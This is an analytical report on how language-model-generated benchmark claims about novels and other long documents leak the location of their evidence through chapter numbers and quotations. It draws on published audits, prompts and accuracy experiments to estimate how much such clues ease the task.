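# Chapter references and quotations that reveal the evidence in generated benchmark questions

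## What a generated test item is and how it can reveal its evidence

Researchers compare language models on standard tests, or benchmarks. Some benchmarks give the model a long document, such as a whole novel, a legal file or a stack of research papers, and ask questions about it. Each question or claim in such a test, together with its correct answer, is an item, and the document it concerns is the source text. The passages of the source text that determine an item's correct answer are its evidence, and finding them is a large part of the task.

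Language models now both write and answer many of these items. A model that writes them is called a generator. Generators sometimes include a location clue, which is wording that shows where the evidence is. The most obvious clues are chapter numbers and quotations. A model that reads such a clue no longer has to search the book, so its score may reflect an easier task than the test's designers intended.

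### Why models write tests on long documents

Researchers use models to write test items mainly because it costs less than having people write them. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) describes NoCha, a benchmark of claims about novels written by people who had already read the books. They usually produced six to ten pairs of claims an hour, and the 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, or about $1.70 per claim. In *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025), models wrote 19,000 claims about 479 out-of-copyright books for about five cents each, or a little under $1,000 in total. At the human rate, the same number would have cost some $32,000, and someone would first have had to find people who had read the books.

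Models save more time as documents get longer. In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced items from 50 documents with people alone, with models alone, and with people correcting models' drafts. The time people needed when working alone rose steeply with document length, while the models' time stayed low. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts rated the models' items slightly lower on average (0.90) than the human items (0.95) and the corrected drafts (0.96). The experts rated difficulty and correctness, among other things, but did not separately rate whether the wording gave the evidence away.

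Cheap items also allow a benchmark's makers to be wasteful. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, had a model write 11,584 questions with answers about 103 novels, then discarded all but 1,124 of them with automatic filters. The English novels in that collection average more than 250,000 tokens. (A token is the unit in which models read text, roughly three quarters of an English word.)

Test questions also need to be new, because once a test has circulated on the web, newer models may train on it or its source documents and score well from memory. In *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of medical case reports, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases that its training could have covered and nearly ten points lower on cases from after its cutoff date. MathArena, the platform that *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes, therefore issues new question sets every month from the previous month's research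 papers. Human writers would struggle to keep this schedule, especially if each source text were a novel.

### Finding the evidence, then reasoning over it

To answer a question about a long document, a model must find the evidence and then work out what follows from it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. At line 1,284 of a long text, a character named Stuart mentions that he is a vegan. The question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to find that line, know that brandade contains fish, and conclude that the answer is Stuart.

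A wrong answer does not show which of the two jobs failed, and a model may give the right answer without finding the line. Banerjee and colleagues therefore ask for the line number as well as the name, and their strictest score counts only responses that get both right. A location clue in the question undermines this kind of test by giving the model information it should have had to find.

How much searching an item requires depends on its evidence scope, which is the amount of text needed to settle it. Karpinska and colleagues asked annotators to sort 121 pairs of claims by scope. A sentence or two was enough for 12.4% of them, 39.7% required one continuous passage, and 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The models in that study were less accurate when the scope was wider, averaging 59.8% on the sentence-level pairs and 41.6% on the whole-book pairs. Chen and colleagues found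 a similar pattern in newer models, which scored 7 to 11 points lower when the evidence was scattered across a document than when it was in one place.

Some items specify a location in the text on purpose. One sample task in *LongBench Pro* is to summarize a victory celebration using only the first section of the text, so the location is part of the assignment. Giving the location is a fault when finding the evidence is part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

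### Claim pairs and the 25% baseline

Test items about novels are often true-or-false claims. The model receives the book and one claim about it, and decides whether the claim is true. Random guessing gets about half of these claims right, and a model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. Karpinska and colleagues addressed both problems by writing the claims in pairs.

A claim pair consists of a true claim and a false one that differ in a single detail. In one pair from Pham and colleagues, masked rustlers steal a herd of cattle from a man named Yeager. The herd later turns up with General Pasquale in the true claim and with Harrison in the false one. The model sees the two claims separately and earns credit only if it judges both correctly. Its pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which it earns credit.

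Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25%, because both answers must be right and each has a 1/2 chance. Guessing that favors one answer does worse. Suppose a model cannot tell the two claims apart and answers "true" with probability *p* each time, independently. It gets the true claim right with probability *p* and the false one right with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected pair accuracy is *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 25%, and drops to 16% at *p* = 0.8. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the single claims right and none of the pairs. All five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in the 2024 NoCha study scored below 25%.

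Scoring by pairs guards against lucky guesses and a habit of saying "true", but not against location clues. If a generator changes one detail of a claim to make the false version, both versions will usually keep any chapter numbers, so the model can go straight to the evidence for each.

### What the chapter numbers in the Alice claim give away

Pham and colleagues found location clues in 15.4% of the claims in one audited sample. Their example, paraphrased, is the claim that Alice's pursuit of the White Rabbit in *Alice in Wonderland* begins when she follows him down a rabbit hole in Chapter 1 and continues through her adventures, including a meeting at the court of the King and Queen of Hearts in Chapter 11, where the Rabbit acts as herald. They call a chapter number or direct quotation of this kind an explicit reference, and they object to it because the model no longer has to find the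 events in the book before checking them.

Without the chapter numbers, the model has to find both events itself. It must find where the pursuit begins and distinguish the court scene from the Rabbit's other appearances, such as the one in which he mistakes Alice for his housemaid. Only then can it compare both events with the claim and consider whether the pursuit connects them.

"Chapter 1" removes the first search, which probably saves little work because the event that starts the story is easy to find. "Chapter 11" removes the second search, so the model no longer has to sort through the Rabbit's appearances. It still has to check that the Rabbit is a herald in that chapter and judge whether the pursuit continues in between. Only the judgment about the pursuit still requires reading beyond those two chapters.

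The chapter numbers also change what kind of item this is. Pham and colleagues distinguish book-level claims, which combine events from at least two chapters, from chapter-level claims, which draw on one. The Alice claim combines two chapters, so it has the form of a book-level claim, but with both numbers given, checking it is mostly two short look-ups. A chapter-level claim requires only one long-distance search, which is finding the right chapter, and a chapter number removes it.

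### What a quotation gives away

A quotation can reveal its source even without a chapter number. Suppose the question about Stuart instead asked which character "has been vegan for years". Those words come from line 1,284, so an ordinary text search would find it, and answering the question would no longer require knowing what brandade is made of. A near-quotation, which is wording that a generator copies or almost copies without quotation marks, leads to the same line.

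A quotation can also damage a true-or-false item. If the false version misquotes the book by one word, a model can compare the quotation with the book's text without considering what the passage means. How much a quotation narrows the search depends on how rare its words are. "Said the King" occurs many times in *Alice* and so helps very little, whereas a full sentence of description will usually occur once.

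Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. The books that Pham and colleagues collected average 90,437 tokens and 23 chapters, which comes to about 3,900 tokens per chapter. One chapter number therefore rules out roughly 96% of an average book. Two chapter numbers leave about 7,900 tokens, or 9%. Real books vary around these averages, as the six novels that the team used for checking claims by hand show:

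| Novel | Tokens | Chapters | Average tokens per chapter | Share of the book in one chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice in Wonderland* | 36,691 | 12 | 3,058 | 8.3% |
| *The Picture of Dorian Gray* | 105,368 | 20 | 5,268 | 5.0% |
| *Frankenstein* | 97,574 | 24 | 4,066 | 4.2% |
| *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* | 98,602 | 27 | 3,652 | 3.7% |
| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 97,968 | 35 | 2,799 | 2.9% |
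| *Anne of the Island* | 111,337 | 41 | 2,716 | 2.4% |

*Alice* is the mildest of the six cases. Naming two chapters narrows the search to about a sixth of the book, while naming two chapters of *Anne of the Island* would narrow it to about a twentieth.

A unique quotation narrows the search much more than a chapter number does. If a sentence has 25 tokens, a round figure chosen for the calculation, an average book contains about 3,600 sentences and an average chapter about 157. The chapter number cuts the candidate sentences from 3,600 to 157, and the quotation cuts them to one. These reductions in relevant text do not translate directly into higher scores, because the model still receives the whole book and has to use the clue.

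### Four faults that are easily confused

Location clues are one of several ways in which an item can fail to test what it should. Four faults in particular tend to get mixed up:

- Contamination means that test items were in the model's training data: in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answers an algebra question from the benchmark MMLU and then writes out the next questions in the test, with their answers, although none of them was in its input.
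- An item can reveal its answer, as in a multiple-choice question from Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, where a model can pick "soda can" without seeing the question because it is the only drink among the options.
- An item can reveal where its evidence is, as the Alice claim does by naming Chapter 11.
- An item can refer to a text or picture that the reader cannot see, as in "What is the logo in the image?", which *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025) gives as an example of a question that is not self-contained, meaning that nobody could understand it on its own.

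Contamination and chapter references need different remedies. Writing items about a new novel helps prevent contamination, but those items can still name the chapter that contains the evidence. If a model has already memorized an item and its answer, it can still recall the answer after the chapter number is removed.

The same words can also be different faults in different tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to delete phrases such as "according to the chapter" or a mention of a numbered section from finished questions. A section number is meaningless to a reader without the source text, but it shows a reader who has the whole document where to look. A single instruction can also address two faults. The generation prompt in *GACC-Bench* (2026) forbids copying the answer's values or necessary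 sentences from the source into a question. Copied values would reveal the answer, and copied sentences would reveal where to look for it.

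## How location clues get into generated items

The claims with explicit references came from an experiment in which Pham and colleagues used the simplest method of generating claims about a novel: they gave a model the whole book and asked for them. The results were poor enough that the team built a different method for the 19,000 claims it released. The experiment is still useful because the team published the prompt and the results of a manual check.

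### Writing claims from the whole book

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, received the full text of a book and wrote pairs of claims about it. For each claim, it also wrote a rationale explaining why the claim was true or false. The prompt contained no sample claims because the book was too long to allow them.

Claude then removed duplicates from its own claims. Pham and colleagues did not ask it to check whether the claims were correct. Its checks would have been unreliable, since its pair accuracy was only 40.3% on NoCha, a benchmark of human-written claims.

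The team then checked 52 claims by hand about the six novels in the table above, which it chose because the annotator knew them well. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 52.

| Result | Claims | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chapters in the rationale | 15 | 28.9% | The claim is valid, but its rationale does not cite the correct chapters |
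| No error | 14 | 26.9% | The annotator found nothing wrong |
| Duplicate | 9 | 17.3% | The claim describes the same events as another claim |
| Explicit reference | 8 | 15.4% | The claim contains a chapter number or a direct quotation |
| Invalid | 6 | 11.5% | The claim is wrong about the book, or the pair does not work as a true and a false claim |

On a poster about the study, Pham and colleagues report a combined error rate of 73%. The five counts add up to 52, so each claim seems to have received only one label. A claim that named a chapter and also had a faulty rationale would therefore be counted in only one row, so more than eight claims may have contained clues.

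Some of the errors are subtle. In one claim about *Anne of the Island*, Anne turns down three proposals because she loves none of the men. The claim was generated as a false one, but it is not entirely false, since Anne either does not love them or has not yet recognized her feelings. Another claim, about *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, mentions that a character is hidden in a nursing home. Its rationale cites Chapters 1, 4, 16 and 20 but omits Chapter 24, where the nursing home comes up.

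The team did not report how many of the eight explicit references were chapter numbers and how many were quotations. The only one it printed, the Alice claim, has two chapter numbers and no quotation.

### What the prompt asked for

Pham and colleagues used one prompt for book-level claims and a nearly identical one for chapter-level claims. The book-level prompt runs in this order:

1. The opening describes the task: write factual statements that combine events from several chapters. They must be objective, specific and "grounded in the involved chapters".
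2. The generator must first brainstorm, looking for closely related events in different chapters. It must keep these notes out of the finished claim.
3. Eight rules for the claim follow. It must be a single sentence, for example, and it must be self-contained. The last two rules ban chapter information, with "In Chapter x, ..." as the example, and quotations from the book.
4. Three rules cover the false version. It must change only one aspect of the true claim, sound plausible but be clearly wrong, and have a similar length and sentence structure.
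5. Next comes the entire book.
6. After the book comes a list of the claims that the generator has already written.
7. The generator must then produce as many valid claims as possible and fill in a form for each. The form has spaces for the brainstorming notes, the claim, the reasoning "including the chapter associated with each event", a "Source" field for the chapters involved, the false version, and the reasoning for the false version.
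8. A closing reminder repeats that claims must be objective and coherent with the book. It ends by demanding events that are "SPECIFIC and DETAILED!!!!!"

The bans on chapter numbers and quotations appear only in step 3, before the book. The closing reminder repeats several other rules but not these two, and the form after the book has two places to enter chapter numbers.

The chapter-level prompt asks for claims about a particular chapter and gives that chapter's number in the first sentence and again in the closing reminder. The number therefore appears just before the generator starts writing, even though the claim must leave it out.

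### Why the generator broke the rules

Pham and colleagues note that the explicit references appeared despite the instructions, but they did not test why. In the team's later method, Claude works from chapter outlines. The printed prompts for that method have the same bans, form and closing reminder, yet a check of 66 of its claims found no explicit references. The form and wording of the prompt therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

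We can't conclude much more than that from the comparison, because the outlines differed from the books in two ways. They were much shorter, and they did not contain the novelists' own sentences. Either difference could have removed the clues. The later method also added a check of whether the claims were valid, although that check did not look for clues.

Pham and colleagues give input length as one reason why outlines work better, citing earlier research in which models followed instructions less well when their input was long. In the experiment with whole books, a text averaging about 90,000 tokens separated the two bans from the point where Claude began to write. Claude also broke the rule against duplicates, which was in the same list. These facts fit the explanation but don't prove it. The Alice claim shows that the problem was not limited to the longest inputs, since *Alice* is by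 far the shortest of the six novels. A breakdown by book could show whether longer novels produced more clues, but with fewer than nine claims per book on average, it would not be very informative.

The form may have made the problem worse, because everything already in a language model's context can influence what it writes next. When Claude wrote a claim, it had just written brainstorming notes about events in particular chapters. From the second claim onward, the previous claim's reasoning and "Source" field also appeared directly above. Chapter numbers were thus close by, while the ban on them was tens of thousands of tokens earlier. This explanation is conjecture, and the same form did no visible harm with outlines, so the form may matter only in combination with something else. Researchers could test the explanation by keeping the whole book and removing the location fields, or by keeping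 the fields and repeating the ban after the book. Pham and colleagues report neither experiment.

Another possible cause is that the generator could copy the novel's prose. This could explain quotations, because a model that sees only an outline has far less of the author's wording to copy. It doesn't explain chapter numbers well, because the outlines were organized by chapter. The numbers were at least as easy to copy from an outline as from a book, yet none appeared in the 66 claims. The share of the 15.4% that copying might explain depends on how many of the eight explicit references were quotations, which is unknown.

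Other benchmark makers have kept the source text away from the generator for a similar reason. In *DR Pixel* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash added facts from the full text of a scientific paper to its abstract, then wrote questions from the expanded abstract. The model located the supporting evidence in the paper only after writing the questions. Hu, Wang and colleagues wanted curiosity to drive the questions, instead of evidence the model could already see. This was a design choice, not a test of whether copying causes clues.

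The demand for specific claims could also encourage clues. The White Rabbit appears many times in *Alice*, and adding "in Chapter 11" is an easy way to specify one appearance. The rule that a claim must be self-contained could have the same effect. *UNIDOC-BENCH* has a similar rule for questions about a large collection of documents. Its annotators reject vague phrases such as "according to this chart", but they accept a question about the benefits of solar energy "mentioned in the 2022 Department of Energy report". That wording makes the question clear but also narrows the search to one document. For the claims about novels, the effect of these demands is again conjecture, and the outline prompts made the same demands without producing clues.

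Two smaller features of the prompt may also have contributed. The example of forbidden chapter information, "In Chapter x, ...", looks like the opening of a sentence, whereas the Alice claim mentions its chapters in the middle and at the end of clauses. A generator could therefore avoid the opening shown in the example and still break the rule by mentioning chapters elsewhere in the sentence. The prompt's only example claims were those in its list of existing claims, so an early claim that contained a chapter number could become a pattern for later ones.

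### How a clue can make a true claim false

A location clue does not always make an item easier. If the clue is wrong, it can make the item's stored answer wrong too.

Suppose the generator had placed the Rabbit's appearance as a herald in Chapter 10 instead of Chapter 11. A careful model would check Chapter 10, fail to find the scene, and judge the claim false. The benchmark would count this as an error, because it lists the claim as true. A less careful model that ignored the chapter number would get credit. The wrong number would also make the evidence harder to find.

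This is a realistic risk because Claude's rationales for 15 of the 52 claims did not cite the correct chapters. Pham and colleagues suspect that Claude invented source chapters because it had no structured list of the book's events to work from. But the 28.9% rate probably overstates the danger to the claims themselves, since some rationales merely left a chapter out, as in the nursing-home example, and that would not make a claim false. The team did not report whether any of the eight explicit references gave a wrong chapter number.

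Inaccurate quotations create the same problem. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models copy from long documents. They asked models to write essays and list supporting passages from the source, and explicitly told them to copy the text exactly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced 8,159 passages. Only 11.06% appeared in the source exactly as written, but in 96.32% an unbroken run of text covering at least half of the passage matched the source, so most were near-quotations.

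The other models in the study varied widely. Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B copied 43.93% of its passages exactly, while Mixtral 8x7B copied only 5.79%. Wright and colleagues studied summaries, not test items, and their test for exact copying counts even a changed comma as a failure. A changed comma would rarely make a claim false, but a changed word might, especially if the claim presents the quotation as what a character said.

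### Why claim pairs do not help

Writing claims in pairs does not prevent any of this. Both versions usually keep any chapter number, whether it is right or wrong.

If the chapter number is wrong, both claims in the pair are false. A model that reads them carefully answers "false" to both. Because the benchmark labels one of the claims true, the model gets no credit for the pair, the same score it would get by always answering "false".

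Quotations can cause a different failure when the altered detail is inside the quotation. Suppose a true claim says the label on Alice's bottle reads "DRINK ME", and the false version changes this to "TASTE ME". A simple program could search the book for each phrase and answer "true" only if it finds the phrase. It would reach 100% pair accuracy on such items without understanding the story.

An altered quotation is most useful as a shortcut when the true claim quotes the book exactly and the altered version appears nowhere in the book. If the false claim had used "EAT ME", the program would have found that phrase too, because it appears on a cake in the same chapter. It would have answered "true" twice and received no credit. The program would also fail if the generator had misquoted the book in the true claim, since neither phrase would match.

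### Newer generators and other kinds of documents

Novels have chapters, but other documents offer many more kinds of location clue, such as page, section, table and equation numbers. *PageRecall* (2026) shows that some of these can lead directly to the evidence. It uses a set of rules, without a model, to find the right page for questions about scientific papers. If a question mentions "Table 3", for instance, one rule looks up the page with that table's caption. Another matches distinctive words in the question to captions. Together, the rules found 42.8% of the pages that held the evidence.

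Equation numbers were less precise. In one 24-page paper, a search for "equation 6" returned the correct page, 7, along with pages 2 and 8, because "(6)" also appeared in a later reference and in a table. The search still ruled out the other 21 pages.

People write such clues too. In *ReGround* (2026), a model reads a reviewer's comment on a scientific paper and has to find the part of the paper it concerns. The researchers removed comments that already named the relevant figure, table or section, because a model could match the reference without understanding the criticism. Reviewers ought to name the table they are discussing, and doing so became a problem only when researchers turned the comments into a search test.

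In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of generated questions, some draft questions referred to labels in the generator's input that a reader of the original document would never see. The benchmark covers reports, regulations and manuals, with up to 2,303 pages for a single question. Its makers organized each document as a tree, with section summaries at the upper levels and individual pages at the bottom. A model wrote questions from the summaries and then refined them with more detailed content, but some of the questions mentioned parts of the tree. The makers added a step to rewrite these questions and then a filter to catch any remaining references. They also filtered out questions with meaningless arithmetic, such as subtracting one page number from another.

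These references are a somewhat different fault, because a label from a hidden tree may confuse the tested model instead of helping it. But they show that a generator can copy labels from its input into a question even when it works from summaries, which is a reason for caution about the outline method's result of no explicit references in 66 claims. *XL-DocBench* reports that 1,519 of 3,550 candidate questions passed all the checks, but not how many failed because they referred to the tree.

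Rewriting does not always remove references to the source, either. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) contains mathematical problems extracted from research documents and rewritten to make sense on their own. In an automatic review of 500 problems, GPT-5.5 judged 67.2% self-contained before rewriting and 94.2% afterward. It checked for faults such as references to outside sections, figures and problem numbers, as well as missing definitions and unexplained notation. Twenty-nine problems were still flagged after rewriting, but the review does not include a count of how many of them still contained a reference.

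*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) is the closest successor to the CLIPPER study for claims written from condensed documents. GPT-4o summarized reports, medical papers, meeting records and stories, then wrote claims from the summaries. Three annotators checked 540 claims and agreed with the assigned labels at least 97% of the time. They checked only whether the labels were right, so the result does not show how many claims contained location clues.

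The closest measurement for a 2026 generator concerns names. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model, to write queries for training a search system. The model received a document and a short description of a hidden quality, such as its style or the reasoning behind a proof. It had to write a query for documents with the same quality, without using names or rare words from the source. Between 1.7% and 6.4% of the queries still contained names or other entities from the source.

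That is well below 15.4%, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The documents in Abdalla and colleagues' study were social media posts, mathematical problems, passages of prose and other texts far shorter than a novel, and the model did not have to list chapters beside each query. No published study appears to have measured how often current models include chapter numbers or quotations in test items when the prompt forbids them. Models have improved a lot since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its rate is weak evidence about generators in late 2026. Even a low rate would matter in a large set of items. If forbidden clues appeared as often as names did in the Qwen queries, a set of 19,000 claims would contain about 320 to 1,220 of them.

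## How much easier an item becomes when its evidence is located

Pham and colleagues write that explicit references make a claim "significantly easier" to verify, but they do not measure how much easier. Their appendix reports accuracy with and without the book's text, by book length, and by where the events occur in the book, but it does not compare claims with and without explicit references. Their audit included only eight claims with such references, too few to measure the difference reliably. If a model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 35 points in either direction.

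The missing number is how many points higher a model scores on an item when the wording reveals where the evidence is and the model still has the whole text. Other experiments give some idea of its size because they made the evidence easier to find, either by putting matching words into the question or by cutting away most of the text. Their gains range from zero to 61 points, but nearly all of them also reflect something besides location.

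### Questions that share no words with their evidence

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this help. The proportion of a question's words that also occur in its evidence was 0.905 for the original needle test and 0.069 for *NoLiMa*.

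They built their items as follows:

1. They wrote a needle, such as "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House."
2. They wrote a question about a related fact, in this case which character has been to Dresden. To see that the needle answers it, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.
3. For some needles they added a question that requires a second step, such as which character has been to the state of Saxony.
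4. They took ten books and removed sentences that resembled the question's keywords or suggested a different answer. They then joined short snippets of these books at random to make the surrounding text.

The team tested 58 combinations of question and needle, placing each needle at 26 positions in each of five texts, for a total of 7,540 tests at every text length. It also calculated a base score for each model from texts of 250 to 1,000 tokens, where there is little to search. Most base scores were high, so the models could generally supply facts such as where the opera house is, and the later drops must come mainly from the longer text.

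| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 79.4% | 68.2% | 57.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 81.5% | 72.1% | 59.5% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 45.7% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1% | 68.8% | 49.0% | 34.3% | 24.5% |

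At 32,000 tokens, about a third of the length of an average book in the CLIPPER collection, 11 of the 13 models in the main experiment scored less than half of their base score. Reasoning before answering helped, but OpenAI's o1 still fell from 99.9% to 31.1% at that length on the ten hardest items. The team limited o1's reasoning and answer to 1,536 tokens, so the model might have done better with a higher limit.

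### Putting the matching words back

These drops show that searching is hard without matching words, but they don't measure how much a clue would help. To measure that, Modarressi and colleagues put matching words back into the questions in two ways and retested Llama 3.3 70B.

The direct version asks about the Semper Opera House by name. Like a quotation clue, it repeats words from the needle, which makes the search easier. It also removes the need to connect the opera house with Dresden, which makes the reasoning easier.

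The multiple-choice version keeps the original question and adds four names, the correct one and three others from the surrounding text. The model still has to make the connection to Dresden, but it can now look up four names instead of searching everything.

| Version of the question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no names | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
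| One step, four names | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two steps, no names | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two steps, four names | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |
| Direct | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

At 32,000 tokens, the names raised accuracy by 36.9 points on one-step questions and 61.3 points on two-step questions. Lucky guesses explain little of this. If the model picked one of the four names at random whenever it did not know the answer, removing those guesses would lower its scores to 90.8% and 82.9%, still leaving gains of about 35 and 57 points. The gains were much smaller at 8,000 tokens (14.6 and 38.9 points), as one would expect if the names mainly help with searching.

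The multiple-choice test is probably the closest published analogue to a location clue, because the text stays the same length and the model still has to do some reasoning. But it likely overstates how much a chapter number would help with a claim about a novel. The names are possible answers as well as search terms, so a model can also work by elimination. More importantly, the original *NoLiMa* questions share almost no words with the evidence, whereas claims about novels usually share many. Even without its chapter numbers, the *Alice* claim mentions the White Rabbit, a rabbit hole, and the King and Queen of Hearts. A model can search for all of these, so adding "Chapter 11" saves it less searching.

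Matching words can also mislead a model. In another test, the team added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as a mention of a newspaper article about Dresden. This reduced the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. A wrong chapter number, or a quotation that also occurs elsewhere in the book, might mislead a model in a similar way, so a clue could lower accuracy on some items.

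### Why evidence scope is a poor substitute for location

On the NoCha benchmark, which uses real novels, the models that Karpinska and colleagues tested were more accurate when the evidence came from a smaller part of the book. Six closed models, which the public can use but not download, averaged 59.8% on sentence-level pairs, 47.6% on single-passage pairs and 41.6% on whole-book pairs. The gap between sentence-level and whole-book pairs is 18.2 points.

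The 18.2 points are an imperfect measure of how much narrowing down the search helps. The figure could be too low because the models were not told where any of the evidence was and still had to find the single sentences themselves. It could also be too high, since the whole-book pairs were different pairs that needed more reasoning, and a location clue would not remove that difficulty.

The sample is also small. Only 15 pairs needed just a sentence or two of evidence, and some models could not process all of those. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 12 of 13 such pairs correctly (92.3%) but only 43.5% of its whole-book pairs. GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same on both (46.2% and 45.5%), but only 26.5% on pairs that needed a passage of intermediate length.

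Evidence scope made far less difference on the CLIPPER claims. Pham and colleagues trained one model on chapter-level claims and another on book-level claims, then tested both models on both kinds. The chapter-trained model scored 80.2% on chapter-level claims and 78.2% on book-level claims, and the book-trained model scored 75.2% and 74.8%. The 18.2-point difference is therefore not a general measure of how much scope matters. The CLIPPER claims came from outlines that list only the main events of each chapter, which may have made the evidence easier to find for both kinds of claim.

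### One story or the whole collection

A second comparison in NoCha keeps the claims the same and changes the amount of text. Karpinska and colleagues used 69 claim pairs about stories from four collections. They gave a model either only the story that a claim was about, which averaged 8,500 tokens, or the entire collection, which had between 80,000 and 129,000 tokens.

Claude 3 Opus suffered most from the extra text. Karpinska and colleagues put its drop at "as much as" 44.5 points, which is a maximum and not its average. Over all 69 pairs, its accuracy fell by 26.1 points, from 63.8% with the story to 37.7% with the collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 11.6 points on the same pairs. The other models could not process every collection, either because the text was too long or because Google's service blocked it, so the fairest comparison of all six uses the 25 pairs that every model completed:

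| Model | Story only | Whole collection | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 48% | 24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 32% | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 56% | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 48% | 0 |

Each pair is worth four points here, so an eight-point drop is a difference of only two pairs. Still, the models differed strikingly. Claude 3 Opus tied for first place when it had only the story and came last when it had the whole collection.

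The drop also varied with the story's position in the collection. For stories in the first third, Claude 3 Opus judged 25 of 34 pairs correctly with the story alone and 13 with the whole collection. For stories in the last third, it judged 6 of 16 correctly with the story alone and 7 with the whole collection. A clue that points to an early chapter may therefore help this model more than one that points to the end, but 16 pairs are too few to be sure.

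### What a clue leaves in place

Giving a model only the relevant story tells it where to look and also removes most of the text, whereas a location clue leaves all of the text in place. This difference matters because long inputs can reduce accuracy even when a model has no trouble finding the evidence, as Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*.

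Researchers took short tasks that models usually do well, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and small programming problems, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question. In a separate check, they asked models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At the longest length, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering those problems fell by 24.2%.

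The team then removed other possible explanations one at a time. It replaced the essays used as filler with blank spaces, which should distract a model much less, but accuracy still fell. It moved the evidence directly before the question, so that distance could not explain the drop, and accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. Finally, it prevented the two models from attending to the filler at all. At 30,000 tokens, their accuracy still fell by between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task.

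The closed models mostly lost less than the open ones. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points on the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost between 0 and 3.9 points on three of them and gained 6.2 on the mathematics task. But a Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions.

These results help to separate the value of a clue from the effect of shortening the text. Let *a* be a model's accuracy with the whole text and no clue, *b* its accuracy with the whole text and a clue, and *c* its accuracy with only the relevant passage. Then:

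*c* − *a* = (*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *b*)

The comparison of stories and collections measures *c* − *a*. A location clue adds *b* − *a*, and *c* − *b* is the loss that remains because the text is still long. If the extra text does not help the model, *c* − *b* is zero or more, so a clue can add at most *c* − *a*. For Claude 3 Opus, the 26.1 points over all 69 pairs are therefore better read as an upper limit on what a clue could have added than as an estimate.

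Extra text seems to hurt more often than it helps, at least when the model already has the evidence for a claim. In *SciClaimEval* (2026), models judged claims from scientific papers against a given piece of evidence, with and without additional context, and usually scored higher without it.

A clue can help beyond this limit if it lets the model answer from a shorter text. Du, Tian and colleagues had Mistral 7B first copy out the evidence and then answer from a new prompt that contained only the copied text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. An AI agent that reads a book through a search tool could use a chapter number in a similar way, by opening only that chapter. It would then avoid both the search and the loss of accuracy caused by the long text, and the clue could be worth nearly the full *c* − *a*.

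### Newer models and evidence handed over directly

Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o scored highest in the original NoCha study, at 55.8%. By early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4%, according to Pham and colleagues. Models have improved a great deal since then, which should make location clues less useful, because a model that already finds the evidence gains nothing from being told where it is.

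Models still struggled with long novels. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested whether seven leading models could summarize a novel's plot, describe the world of the story and report how much time passes in it. None remained reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, which is shorter than the average CLIPPER book. But these tasks draw on the whole novel, and a chapter number would help little with most of them, so the results don't show that the models struggled because they had to search for evidence.

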